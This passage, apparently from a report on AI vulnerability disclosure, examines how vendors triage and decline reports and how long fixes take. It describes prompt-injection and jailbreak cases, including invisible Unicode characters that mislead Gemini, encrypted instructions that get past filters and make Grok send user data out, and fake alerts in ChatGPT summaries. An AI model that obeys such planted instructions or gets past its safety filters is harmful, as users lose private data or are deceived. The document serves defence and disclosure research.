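The researchers also compared vendors' policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. News coverage probably exaggerates the gap, because journalists notice offensive answers more easily than data leaks.

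### One flaw, several vendors

A flaw in a model can affect every product built on it, and some attacks work on models from several companies. Piao and colleagues suggest that a company using someone else's model should either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model it uses and where to report flaws in it. At present, researchers usually have to find this out themselves and contact each company separately.

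According to Piao and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and others, called for standard reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The systems' forms had 7 to 53 fields and classified flaws in different ways, so a researcher couldn't easily reuse one vendor's report for another. Only Google and CERT asked whether the researcher had published the flaw or planned to, although recipients said they needed this information to set priorities.

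Suppose a researcher finds that one planted instruction misleads assistants from three companies. With FLARE-AI, the report would reach them as follows:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops and directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because merely possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime.
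2. The form shows the fields that fit the answers. Six are compulsory, and a detailed report can fill up to 30. The researcher selects all three assistants as affected systems.
3. The software produces one file in a format that other programs can read, and can convert it to suit recipients such as CERT.
4. It suggests the three developers, along with any relevant coordinators and public databases. The researcher chooses among them, and the software sends the report by email or directly into their systems.

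FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy of a report by default, and researchers can download the file and send it themselves. Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had found, and Longpre and colleagues changed it in response. They haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes.

A shared form would help most when the same flaw affects several products. It would have saved OX Security less work on its 30 or more reports about STDIO, because attackers reached the command in different ways and each developer needed separate evidence. Sending a report to more recipients also increases the risk that an unpatched flaw will leak, and the first vendor to announce a fix may reveal the flaw in everyone else's product. The researcher should therefore leave public databases out of the first mailing and agree on a single publication date with all the vendors.

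## Weighing a vendor's reasons for declining a report

A vendor that declines a report usually gives its reason in a sentence or two, or picks a label such as "Not Applicable" on a bug bounty platform. The same few reasons recur. Some are claims about the flaw, such as that it harms only the person who typed the attack. Others concern the report or the vendor's own rules, and leave open whether the flaw is real. New evidence can overturn a claim about the flaw, but a report sent to the wrong programme usually needs to be submitted to a different one.

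### Expected behaviour

A coding agent that deletes a file because its user asked it to is working properly, and a vendor can fairly decline a report about it. Anthropic made a serious version of the same argument when it defended MCP's STDIO transport, since the transport exists to start programs. The argument is much weaker if the vendor's engineers expect the behaviour but the user wouldn't, or if someone other than the user can trigger it.

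xAI's chatbot Grok provides an early case. In Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, from December 2024, Rehberger tried a list of known attacks on Grok, including one that sent data out. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes Rehberger's account of what happened next. He answered xAI's questions about severity and impact for several weeks, and xAI then closed every issue as "Informational". Vendors generally use that label when they accept what a researcher observed but don't see a flaw that they need to fix.

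This may have been reasonable for some items on the list. For instance, Grok could display clickable links to phishing sites, but displaying links is an ordinary chatbot feature. It's hard to say the same of the data leak, because nobody who asks a chatbot about a document expects it to send their details to the document's author.

The best evidence of whether a behaviour is expected is what the vendor wrote before it received the report. If the vendor promised on a help page that the product asks before it sends anything, then sending without asking can't be expected behaviour. If the vendor made no such promise, the researcher can ask whether it would be willing to describe the behaviour to customers on a help page. If it would be embarrassed to do so, it probably doesn't regard the behaviour as a feature.

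### Social engineering

Social engineering means tricking a person instead of a machine. Security teams often decline reports of it because no patch can stop people from believing lies. In 2025, Google declined a report about invisible text in Gemini on these grounds.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains a block of "tag" characters that are invisible on screen but that some language models read as ordinary letters. Unicode's designers intended them to mark the language of a text. Few programs now need them, although the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales still do. Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at FireTail, which sells software that monitors companies' use of AI, tested whether an attacker could use these characters to give an assistant text that people can't see.

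*ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, written under the name vict0ni, describes sending a calendar invitation that looked normal in the calendar. When Gemini read the event to the invited user, it gave a false organiser and a link chosen by the attacker, even if the user hadn't accepted the invitation. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) recounts another demonstration, in which invisible text led Gemini to recommend a malicious site for buying a cheap phone.

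FireTail reported the attack to Google on 18 September 2025 and received a "no action" reply, according to Cyber Security News. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reasoning as FireTail relayed it. Google said the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that acting on it "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

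Google has a point, because in both demonstrations the harm comes only if a person believes something false and acts on it, and an attacker could openly put a false organiser in an invitation. But the victim can check a false claim they can see. Here the calendar showed the correct information and Gemini contradicted it, so the deception came from the product the user relies on to read the calendar. For any report like this, it is useful to ask whether the product only passes on false information or makes it more believable, as Gemini did here.

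An engineer can easily test Google's other claim, that a fix wouldn't help, by deleting the tag characters before the text reaches the model and seeing whether the attack still works. Cyber Security News reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appear to delete them already. This wouldn't end phishing, but it would force attackers to use text the victim can see. It would have almost no downside, as long as the filter preserved the few flag emoji that use tag characters.

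The word "only" is the hardest part to judge. Google's own researchers had already described a larger danger in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which warns that instructions hidden in untrusted data can make Gemini mishandle its users' "data or permissions". Earlier in 2025, Google had also accepted a report by Nassi and colleagues, whose attacks used calendar invitations too. Those invitations made Gemini take actions, such as opening a window in the victim's home, whereas FireTail's changed what it said.

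That difference fits Google's published rules, which accept an injection if it changes or leaks a victim's data. It also suggests that the argument would have been settled by a demonstration of invisible text making Gemini send an email or delete an event, since "only" would then be wrong. The press coverage raised this possibility, but FireTail's demonstrations didn't include it.

Later evidence about real attackers supports both sides. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that on 9 February 2026 Microsoft saw a sharp rise in emails containing tag characters, which lasted about three months. The senders put the characters inside financial words so that email filters looking for those words would miss them. The messages Microsoft sampled held no instructions for AI assistants. Criminals therefore use the technique at scale, though not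 yet in the way FireTail feared.

Google doesn't seem to have blocked hidden text in general. In January 2026, FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* found that a related method, which hides text behind an emoji, still worked on Gemini.

### Harm only to the user's own session

In most jailbreaks, the only person who can launch the attack is also the only person it affects, so the attacker gains nothing at anyone else's expense. Whether the vendor should accept a report therefore depends on who supplies the malicious text and who suffers from it, and the same technique can justify accepting one report and declining another.

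In *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), for example, Adversa AI, which sells security products for AI agents, encrypted its instructions and supplied the key with them. A content filter doesn't run code, so it can't decrypt the instructions. The model decrypts them with its tool for running code, then tends to trust them more than text from a web page because they look like the result of its own work.

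The researchers typed the attack into Gemini themselves. It got Gemini to reveal its system prompt and explain how to build an incendiary weapon, which its safety filters normally prevent. No other user's data was at risk, so Google could rightly decline to treat this as a security flaw, even though the weapon instructions matter for safety.

On Grok, the encrypted text was on a web page. When the user asked only for a summary of the page, Grok sent the user's name, approximate location, subscription type and prompts from that conversation to the attacker's server. The user saw no warning. A vendor that looked only at the Gemini demonstration might wrongly conclude that the technique can't hurt anyone else.

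A test with two accounts can usually show whether an attacker could use a flaw against someone else. FireTail's emoji test, as published, would have failed this check because the tester also typed a visible explanation of how to decode the hidden text. A stranger might be able to send both the hidden text and the explanation in an email, but someone would need to demonstrate that.

Researchers also have to prove that what they obtained is real. Chatbots readily invent a password file or a set of secret instructions when asked for one, and a vendor should reject a report based on such an invention. Adversa's repeated attempts to extract the Gemini system prompt produced the same text, which matched copies that other researchers had extracted independently. Invented text would probably have changed between attempts. But a real system prompt may contain nothing that helps an attacker, so a vendor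 could still have reason to decline the report.

### Not reproducible

A vendor can't fix a flaw it can't observe, so a triager who follows the researcher's steps and can't reproduce the flaw is right to say so. But that result covers only those steps, and often only a few attempts at them.

In April 2026 Permiso, which sells identity security products, reported a flaw in how ChatGPT summarises web pages. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes how text added to a page made ChatGPT end a normal summary with a fake security alert. The alert looked like part of ChatGPT and could contain a clickable link or a QR code. ChatGPT also loaded images from the attacker's server, which revealed the user's IP address and when ChatGPT produced the answer.

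OpenAI's bug bounty programme on Bugcrowd received the report on 29 April. The next day OpenAI marked it "Not Reproducible", citing insufficient detail. Permiso sent a new version on 1 May with more steps and screenshots.

The first rejection may well have been fair. The original report's title described the flaw as leading to cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's code runs inside someone else's web page. XSS would be much more serious than a fake alert, but Permiso's published research doesn't demonstrate it, and the second report's title omitted it. A triager who looked for XSS could understandably have found none.

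According to CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026), a summary by a software management company, The Register reproduced the flaw on 29 May, the day Permiso published. Nobody should therefore have read the April verdict as a finding that ChatGPT was safe. The April report may still have contained too little detail, since the journalists had the public write-up to work from.

Chance can produce the same verdict on a perfectly good report. Suppose a researcher succeeds in eight of 20 attempts, or 40%. If 40% is the true rate, a triager who tries three times has a 22% chance of seeing nothing. But 20 attempts don't fix the rate precisely, and anything from about 19% to 64% is compatible with eight successes at 95% confidence. The vendor should plan for the low end:

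| True success rate | Chance that three attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one success |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 5% | 3 |
| 40% | 22% | 6 |
| 19% | 53% | 15 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |

These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the vendor tests the same version of the product. If the vendor says it made 15 attempts on the reported version and all of them failed, the researcher should check whether the attack still works. If it made only three, that is too few to contradict the report. Often the quickest way to resolve the disagreement is for the researcher to run the attack while the vendor watches its logs.

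A reproducible attack can also fail to meet a programme's rules. For example, an attack that works 40% of the time would miss OpenAI's 50% threshold for hijacking an agent. A vendor should say whether it declined a report because the attack fell below its threshold or because it couldn't reproduce the attack.

### Duplicate

OpenAI first classified Permiso's second report as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier one. *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (Expert Insights, 2026) confirms this order and says Expert Insights asked OpenAI for comment. Permiso asked for further discussion on 7 May and published three weeks later.

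The labels are confusing together because "Not Applicable" suggests that there is nothing to fix, while "Duplicate" means only that someone else reported the issue first. OpenAI may have accepted the earlier report and been working on it, or it may have rejected that one too. Permiso's timeline doesn't show which. Either way, the behaviour still worked four weeks after OpenAI closed the second report.

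A duplicate verdict is correct if one fix would deal with both reports. This can be hard to judge from a report's title, as with ChatGPhish. Blocking outside images would stop the QR codes and the tracking, but the fake alert and its link would remain. Marking links that come from the summarised page would help with the link but not the images. If the earlier report covered only images, which researchers had been reporting to OpenAI since 2023, Permiso's was only partly a duplicate.

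The vendor can settle this without revealing another researcher's work. It can give the date of the earlier report, say in a sentence what the two reports have in common, and tell the second researcher when the fix is ready. If the second attack still works after the fix, the reports weren't duplicates in practice, and the vendor should reopen the later one. Doing this routinely would address much of Thacker's complaint.

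### Out of scope

Reporting programmes need limits, and a team that investigates stolen data may be the wrong one to handle offensive answers from an AI product. When a vendor calls a report "out of scope", it is telling the researcher who will handle the problem or whether it will pay for the report. It isn't judging the problem to be harmless, although vendors and researchers sometimes treat the phrase that way.

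Adversa never told Google about its Gemini attack, because Google's vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) overstates the restriction by saying the researchers "could not disclose" the attack. The exclusion ruled out a reward, but Google accepts reports of jailbreaks inside the product, and Adversa could still have warned the company. By August the attack worked much less often on Gemini, but Adversa can't tell whether Google had updated its filters or the model.

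The exclusion matched what Adversa had shown on Gemini, but it is less certain that it matched what the technique could do there. Adversa's lead researcher, Rony Utevsky, says in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* that the data theft doesn't work on Gemini because its code tool can't reach outside websites. But in Adversa's own description, Grok sent the data with its browsing tool, not from the code it ran, and Gemini also has a browsing tool. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a separate attack that used that tool to send a user's saved information and location to an attacker. Tenable rated the flaw high.

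So a closed code tool can't be the whole explanation. Google may have restricted the browsing tool since Tenable's research, or Gemini may refuse the final step for some other reason. A researcher who combined Adversa's way in with a working way to send data out would have a report that Google's rules cover. If the attempt failed, that would be good evidence that the jailbreak label was right.

Researchers can most easily challenge a scope decision by quoting the vendor's policy, as it stood on the day of the report, to show that it covers the harm. If no rule covers it, they can ask which team takes such reports. If the vendor can't name one, it is in effect refusing to deal with the problem.

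### Cannot be fixed

Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) agrees with David C that the model can't be relied on to solve prompt injection, and compares guardrails to a barrier put up along a dangerous bend instead of rebuilding the road. As a reason for declining a report, though, the model's unreliability addresses only one step in the causal chain.

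Adversa makes this argument about its own attack, writing, "You do not need to fix this at the model layer." It advises quarantining untrusted pages, much as CaMeL does, and showing the user the complete address of any new destination and asking before the agent contacts it. Adversa also recommends watching for suspicious sequences of actions, which its own product does, but the first two measures don't require buying anything. A rule like OpenAI's index of public addresses should also stop the Grok leak.

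xAI hasn't publicly said that the flaw can't be fixed, or given any other reason. Adversa reported it on 3 June 2026, both directly and through xAI's bug bounty. xAI acknowledged the report without giving a date for a fix and didn't answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa published the next day without the attack text. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, didn't respond to The Register either. A researcher can at least dispute a bad reason, and silence gives them nothing to work with.

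The answer is sound for some harms, such as a false summary of a malicious email, which even CaMeL can't prevent. A vendor that says so is being honest, and might reasonably add a warning or show the original text next to the summary. The researcher can test a broader claim by naming one link that ordinary code could remove and estimating what users would lose. The researcher's case is much stronger if a rival product has already removed that link.

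### The same attack on different products

Reports to several vendors are the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on these answers, since the attack stays roughly the same while the vendor changes. Invisible tag characters offer the longest series:

| Product | What the researcher showed | Vendor's answer | Later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2024) | Stolen data hidden in invisible characters | Low severity at first, then a patch | FireTail's 2025 attack failed |
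| Grok (2024) | Reading and writing invisible text, among other issues | "Informational" | FireTail's 2025 attack worked |
| Gemini (2025) | A false meeting organiser and a malicious link | "No action" | FireTail's 2026 emoji variant worked |

Microsoft's better response doesn't prove that it takes the subject more seriously. Rehberger's report on Copilot showed private data leaking, which almost every vendor counts as a security flaw, while FireTail's report on Gemini showed false statements. The Grok case is more awkward for the vendor, because Rehberger had told xAI about invisible text and demonstrated a data leak, and Grok was still reading such text the following year.

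DeepSeek was also susceptible in FireTail's 2025 test. The makers of ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude had no report to respond to because the attack failed on their products. Amazon, which sells access to models, has taken a public position closer to theirs. BGR quotes Amazon's engineers as calling protections against hidden text "fundamental components" of important AI applications.

Vendors disagreed about invisible characters before chatbots were common. In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, at the University of Cambridge, warned 19 software suppliers that such characters could make the code a human reviewer sees differ from the code the computer runs. All 19 confirmed receiving the report, and nine committed to a patch. The suppliers disagreed partly about who should fix the problem. A compiler, which turns code into a working program, could reject the characters, but a code editor or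 a website that stores code could display a warning, so each supplier could say the fix was another's responsibility.

AI vendors that build both the model and the product around it can't so easily leave a flaw for another company to fix. But their products differ in ways that can justify different responses to the same report. An assistant that reads calendar entries from strangers is more exposed to attack than one that sees only what the user pastes in. An assistant that can open web addresses can leak data, and one that shows the original message beside its summary gives the user a chance to notice a false summary. A researcher should check that the same text, sent by the same kind of stranger, does the same harm in both products before treating one vendor's acceptance of a report as proof that another was wrong to decline it.

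## Why vendors choose quick patches and respond slowly

Vendors nearly always give a technical reason when they decline a report or fix only part of a flaw. They rarely mention staffing, budgets or deadlines, although these probably matter a good deal. Seven non-technical explanations are common, but the evidence for them is uneven, and hardly any of it comes from inside the large AI vendors.

In the table, "measured" means somebody counted something, "reported by insiders" means people who do the work described it, and "inferred" means the explanation fits the public facts but nobody in a position to know has confirmed it.

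| Explanation | Grade | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Too many poor or AI-generated reports | Measured, and reported by insiders | Open-source projects and bounty platforms |
| Pressure to release features | Reported by insiders | A survey of security leaders at many kinds of company |
| Mitigations that some teams never adopt | Gaps measured, reasons inferred | Outsiders' retests of ChatGPT |
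| Severity scores that fit AI flaws badly | Scores measured, effect on delay inferred | Academic scoring and published ratings |
| Split ownership between model and product teams | Inferred | Attacks that cross several teams' code |
| Triage staff judged on speed | Inferred | Researchers' experience of quick rejections |
| Harm that falls on customers | Inferred | Economic reasoning |

### Report volume and triage load

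The most detailed public record of a flood of security reports comes from curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the project's security work almost as it happens. curl isn't an AI-integrated product and has far less money than an AI vendor, so its record shows how such a flood affects a security team, but not how badly it affects any AI vendor.

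*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that curl was getting three or four security reports a week in September 2025. Many reports from this period were made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one in which a language model had invented the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell below 5%, and curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

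The reports then became much better and much more numerous. By April, the share of reports that were confirmed was back to 15–16%, at about twice the 2025 volume (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). In October, Stenberg wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring (2026, *ignore the slop*). That month, the project received about ten new reports a day for a stretch (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*).

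Good reports take longer to assess than bad ones. Stenberg says that assessment takes hours to days per issue, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. If assessment takes an average of four hours of one person's time, it took about 14 hours a week in 2025. Ten reports a day would take 280 hours a week, a full working week for each of the seven people on curl's 2025 security team. In May, Stenberg said that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours (quoted in Willison, 2026).

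AI vendors are also adding to the volume of reports. In November, at curl's request, Anthropic's scanning service sent the project a single email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The curl team confirmed five (11%), judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. Stenberg writes that the patch suggested for the remaining one would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

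*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among reports that maintainers had decided on, those involving AI were about as likely to be valid as others from the same project and quarter. For bugs that an AI had discovered by itself, the share of valid reports was 11 percentage points lower, and 62% of the reports had no clear verdict. Maintainers rejected 24% of the AI-written tests meant to trigger a bug, compared with 5% of other such tests.

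Stenberg says that every recent security report to curl involved AI, far more than the 8% Liu and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Liu and colleagues studied public reports of all kinds of bugs and counted AI use only when the discussion showed some sign of it. Stenberg sees private security reports and judges mainly from their length and style.

Bounty platforms have had a similar surge in reports, with less improvement in quality. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which handles reports for OpenAI, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false positives or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. On 1 October Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027. Google said the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends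 Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google was still getting so many bad reports possibly because it had been offering up to $31,337 per report, while curl had stopped paying.

Google's suspension doesn't cover its AI products, which have a separate programme. But Google encouraged researchers to submit to its other programmes, so some of the load may move to the people who triage reports about Gemini.

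Report volume is therefore the best-documented of the seven explanations, but it can't account for everything, because vendors were slow before the surge in reports. OpenAI marked the ChatGPT image leak "won't fix" in April 2023. Even earlier, researchers had told the makers of several commercial language-processing systems that invisible characters could mislead those systems. Most of the makers didn't fix the problem at the time, according to Piao and colleagues.

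### Flaws that companies paid to find

In a penetration test, a company hires a firm to attack its own software, so it gets findings it asked for from people it chose and doesn't have to sort through a flood of strangers' reports. If bad reports were the main obstacle to fixing flaws, companies should fix most of what these tests find.

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 security tests that Cobalt ran at nearly 3,000 organisations. Companies had resolved 38% of the high-risk findings from tests of AI and language-model systems, up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test. The figure was 77% for APIs, the interfaces programs use to exchange data, according to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse*. Cobalt sells these tests, so it benefits if companies worry about the numbers, and most of its customers are not large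 AI vendors. But the gap between AI and APIs is hard to explain by the quality of the reports, since the same firm tested both.

The gap may exist partly because nobody knows how to repair the flaw, or because the flaw is in a model the company rents from somebody else. Priorities probably matter too. In a 2025 survey reported in Business Wire's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, 52% of security leaders said they were under pressure to put speed ahead of security. These are insiders' accounts, but the leaders worked at many kinds of company, and the survey didn't cover what they had left unfixed as a result.

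For AI vendors, the link to release pressure is only inferred. Piao and colleagues note that 72% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, ran a bug bounty, more than the share of AI vendors with any reporting channel. They suggest that many AI vendors are young companies that put growth first. That is plausible, but it wouldn't explain slow responses from Microsoft or Google.

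Executives may not know how late their fixes are. In Cyentia's survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixing flaws, compared with 15% of practitioners. The practitioners are more likely to be right because they are closer to the work. An executive who believes the deadlines are being met has little reason to hire more engineers.

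### Ownership, triage targets and severity scores

The three links in the SearchLeak attack chain appear to have belonged to different teams, and any of them could reasonably have waited for another to act. The company that trains the model can also wait for the product's developers to limit permissions, while the developers wait for a model that is harder to fool. No insider has described this happening at a large AI vendor. Split ownership is an inference from how the attacks work, and flaws that teams simply overlooked would often look the same from outside.

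It is also unclear why some teams never adopt a mitigation. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the developers of ChatGPT's iPhone and Mac apps didn't know about the website's address check, had postponed adding it or had decided against it. Each explanation would need a different remedy. A shared library that applies the check automatically would help if the developers didn't know about it, but not if they had deliberately rejected it.

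Bug hunters sometimes suspect that bounty platforms judge triage staff on how quickly they reply to and close reports. Such targets would reward fast rejections over slow investigations, but no platform is known to have published its targets. Earlier research reviewed by Piao and colleagues found that slow replies, arguments over severity and thin feedback regularly frustrate bug hunters, but it did not establish that these targets are the cause. For instance, the quick rejection of the first ChatGPhish report could have resulted from either haste or a fair assessment.

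Responding quickly isn't harmful in itself. In 2025, a member of curl's security team replied to new reports within an hour on average. The people replying were experienced maintainers who could change the code themselves, so they could answer quickly and revise that answer later.

Severity scores affect which reports an engineer opens first, and they don't fit AI flaws well. CVSS 3.1 rates an attack's complexity as low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, or high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A prompt injection that works one time in ten fits neither description well. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) scored eight prompt injection attacks with another common scheme, the OWASP Risk Rating, and the scores ranged from 1.9 (medium) to 4.4 (critical). Some of that spread reflects real differences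 between the attacks, and language models did some of the scoring.

Nobody has measured whether a low score delays the fix for an AI flaw. It probably does, since scores are meant for ranking. But a vendor that ignored scores would need another way to decide what to do first, and reporters are poor judges of severity. The curl maintainers found that over 90% of submissions in recent years were quickly rated below high severity.

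curl's maintainers can't simply throw out the minor ones either. If they refuse a CVE entry for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will issue it, as Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains. Secrecy also takes time. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argues on a mailing list for open-source security that handling a flaw privately can itself lengthen the time to a patch.

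### A simple model of the choice

Suppose that no team is overworked and everybody understands the flaw. A vendor may still prefer to patch each attack as it arrives, because patching is cheaper for the vendor. It has a financial reason to keep patching as long as

n × c + s × H < R + L

where

- n is the number of further patches it expects to need, and c is the cost of each;
- H is the harm to everyone that a redesign would prevent, and s is the share of that harm the vendor bears itself, through refunds, fines, lawsuits and lost customers;
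- R is the cost of the redesign, and L is the income lost from features that the redesign removes or slows down.

Larkpost, the invented email assistant, provides an example. The figures are also invented and cover three years. Larkpost expects six more patches at $150,000 each, or $0.9 million in total. Attacks that a redesign would have stopped will cost Larkpost and its customers a combined $10 million. The redesign would cost $2 million and lose Larkpost another $3 million in sales.

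| Share of the harm that Larkpost bears | Cost of patching | Cost of redesign | Cheaper for Larkpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.4 million | $5 million | Patching |
| 25% | $3.4 million | $5 million | Patching |
| 41% | $5.0 million | $5 million | No difference |
| 60% | $6.9 million | $5 million | Redesign |

At 5%, Larkpost saves $3.6 million by patching, while its customers lose $9.5 million that a redesign would have saved them. Nobody at Larkpost needs to be careless for this to happen. If a large customer's contract made Larkpost pay for data leaks, or a regulator fined it for them, its share could pass 41% and the same managers would choose the redesign. (Customers would also lose some useful features, so their gain from the redesign would be less than $9.5 million.)

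curl offers a small piece of insider evidence that bearing the harm changes behaviour. Its licence guarantees nothing, so no law obliges the maintainers to fix anything. Stenberg writes that they fix flaws partly to protect the project's reputation, and partly because some of them sell support contracts that promise secure releases.

With a 5% share, Larkpost would need 30 patches, not six, before a redesign cost no more than patching. Thirty patches for a single cause once seemed far-fetched, but Stenberg reports that whenever curl announces a set of fixes, an "army of AI-using researchers" searches them for omissions and similar mistakes. If the same happens to AI-integrated products, superficial fixes will not last as long, so relying on them will cost more.

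Better models also make redesigns cheaper, as the tests of CaMeL suggested. If Larkpost's lost sales fell from $3 million to $1 million, a 21% share of the harm would be enough to justify the redesign. A vendor that expects redesigns to get cheaper has a good reason to patch now and redesign in a year or two, though it could use the same reason to postpone the redesign indefinitely.

The model is an inference, since no vendor is known to have published such a calculation, and the harm, H, is the hardest figure to estimate. Neither Cato nor Check Point knew of any real attacks using the flaws they found. A vendor that concludes there were none will set H close to zero and choose a quick patch. It may be right, but it may also have missed attacks that leave no trace on the victim's side.

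Teams within a company also have different stakes in the decision. At Larkpost, the product team would lose the $3 million in sales, the security team would do the patching, and the legal department would handle the claims. Even at a 60% share, when redesigning would benefit the company as a whole, the product team would gain nothing. Someone senior enough to answer for all three budgets has to make the decision.

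### How long fixes have taken

The table lists cases from the earlier sections with reasonably firm dates for both the report and the fix.

| Flaw | Product | Reported | Fixed | Time | What is known of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks | Channel restriction |
| Image leak | Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | By 15 June 2023 | At most 68 days | Channel restriction |
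| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days | Not published |
| Notification flaws | Gemini | 17 August 2025 | 14 November 2025 | 89 days | Better content filter |
| Calendar invitations | Gemini | 22 February 2025 | Late June 2025 | About 4 months | Approvals, address handling and a filter |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 days | Not published |
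| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months | Not published |
| Image leak | ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | December 2023 | About 8 months | Partial address check |

Half of these took 89 days or less. The dates are approximate. For example, Google confirmed the fix for the Gemini notification flaws on 14 November, but it may have been working earlier.

These eight cases are a selected sample, so their average may not be typical. Security firms choose which findings to publish, and a flaw fixed in three days is less interesting to write about, which makes vendors look slower than they are. Unfixed flaws have the opposite effect because they have no date in the last column. The Grok data leak, for example, still worked 77 days after Adversa reported it. The sample also omits reports that vendors declined and any covered by a non-disclosure agreement.

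The table also doesn't show how much of each delay was waiting and how much was engineering. Eighty days might be a week of engineering after ten weeks in a queue, or the reverse. ZombieAgent is unusual because its reproduction date is known. Bugcrowd reproduced it within four days, so almost all of the delay came after triage. Stenberg describes the opposite at curl, where assessment is slow and repair is quick. The two kinds of software may really differ in this way, since a filter or an address rule needs testing against millions of ordinary requests before release, but one case is far too few to establish that.

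### Slow fixes that are better fixes

A vendor that rewrites how a product handles outside text will take longer than one that blocks a phrase. A delay can therefore be a sign that the vendor is being careful, but a researcher who knows only how long the vendor has taken can't tell whether that is the reason.

Cobalt makes this argument about its own figures. Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot* reports that in 2025 companies fixed few serious flaws in language-model systems, but did so in a median of 19 days, faster than for any other type of system. A year later they had resolved many more, and the median had risen to 36 days.

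The median time to fix flaws can rise even when companies are doing better work. Suppose companies fix the 21 easiest of 100 flaws one year, and the next year fix 21 equally easy ones plus 17 harder ones. The easy flaws take as long as before, but the median rises because it now falls near the slowest of the easy group. However, Cobalt's figures don't show how thorough any of the fixes were, so companies may also have become slower at everything.

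The published cases give this explanation mixed support. Google's improved filter for the Gemini notification flaws took longer than Microsoft's channel restriction in Bing Chat, even though the restriction removed more of the problem. OpenAI's index of public addresses must have taken time to build, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI had no fix for the first eight months after the ChatGPT image leak was reported.

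While a vendor works on a deep fix, it can block the reported attack with a quick rule. The explanation that a vendor is slow because it is working on a deeper fix is therefore most believable when it has blocked the attack within days, told the researcher what the longer work will change, and given a date. If the original attack still works after four months, a plan for a better fix explains only part of the delay.

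### Fast and thorough responses

The Cyentia Institute found that companies with ongoing security testing programmes were 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as companies that test only for compliance or as needed. The programmes may not explain the whole difference, because companies that run them probably also have more staff and money.

In open-source software, several recent efforts have sped up responses by moving work from the people who receive reports to the people who send them. GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). OpenAI's programme for finding flaws in open-source software supplies patches. By late October, its partners had developed and tested 661 patches, and maintainers had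 accepted 458 of them, or 69% (Otto, 2026, *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*).

Michael Aiello, an OpenAI security executive, said at the conference Otto covered that most AI-generated reports probably describe real bugs, but that some maintainers have stopped accepting them because they can't tell which are worth their time. He advised people who find flaws to write for a single reader and to use their own resources to coordinate the fix. OpenAI did this for recent flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, though Aiello admitted that it hadn't gone perfectly.

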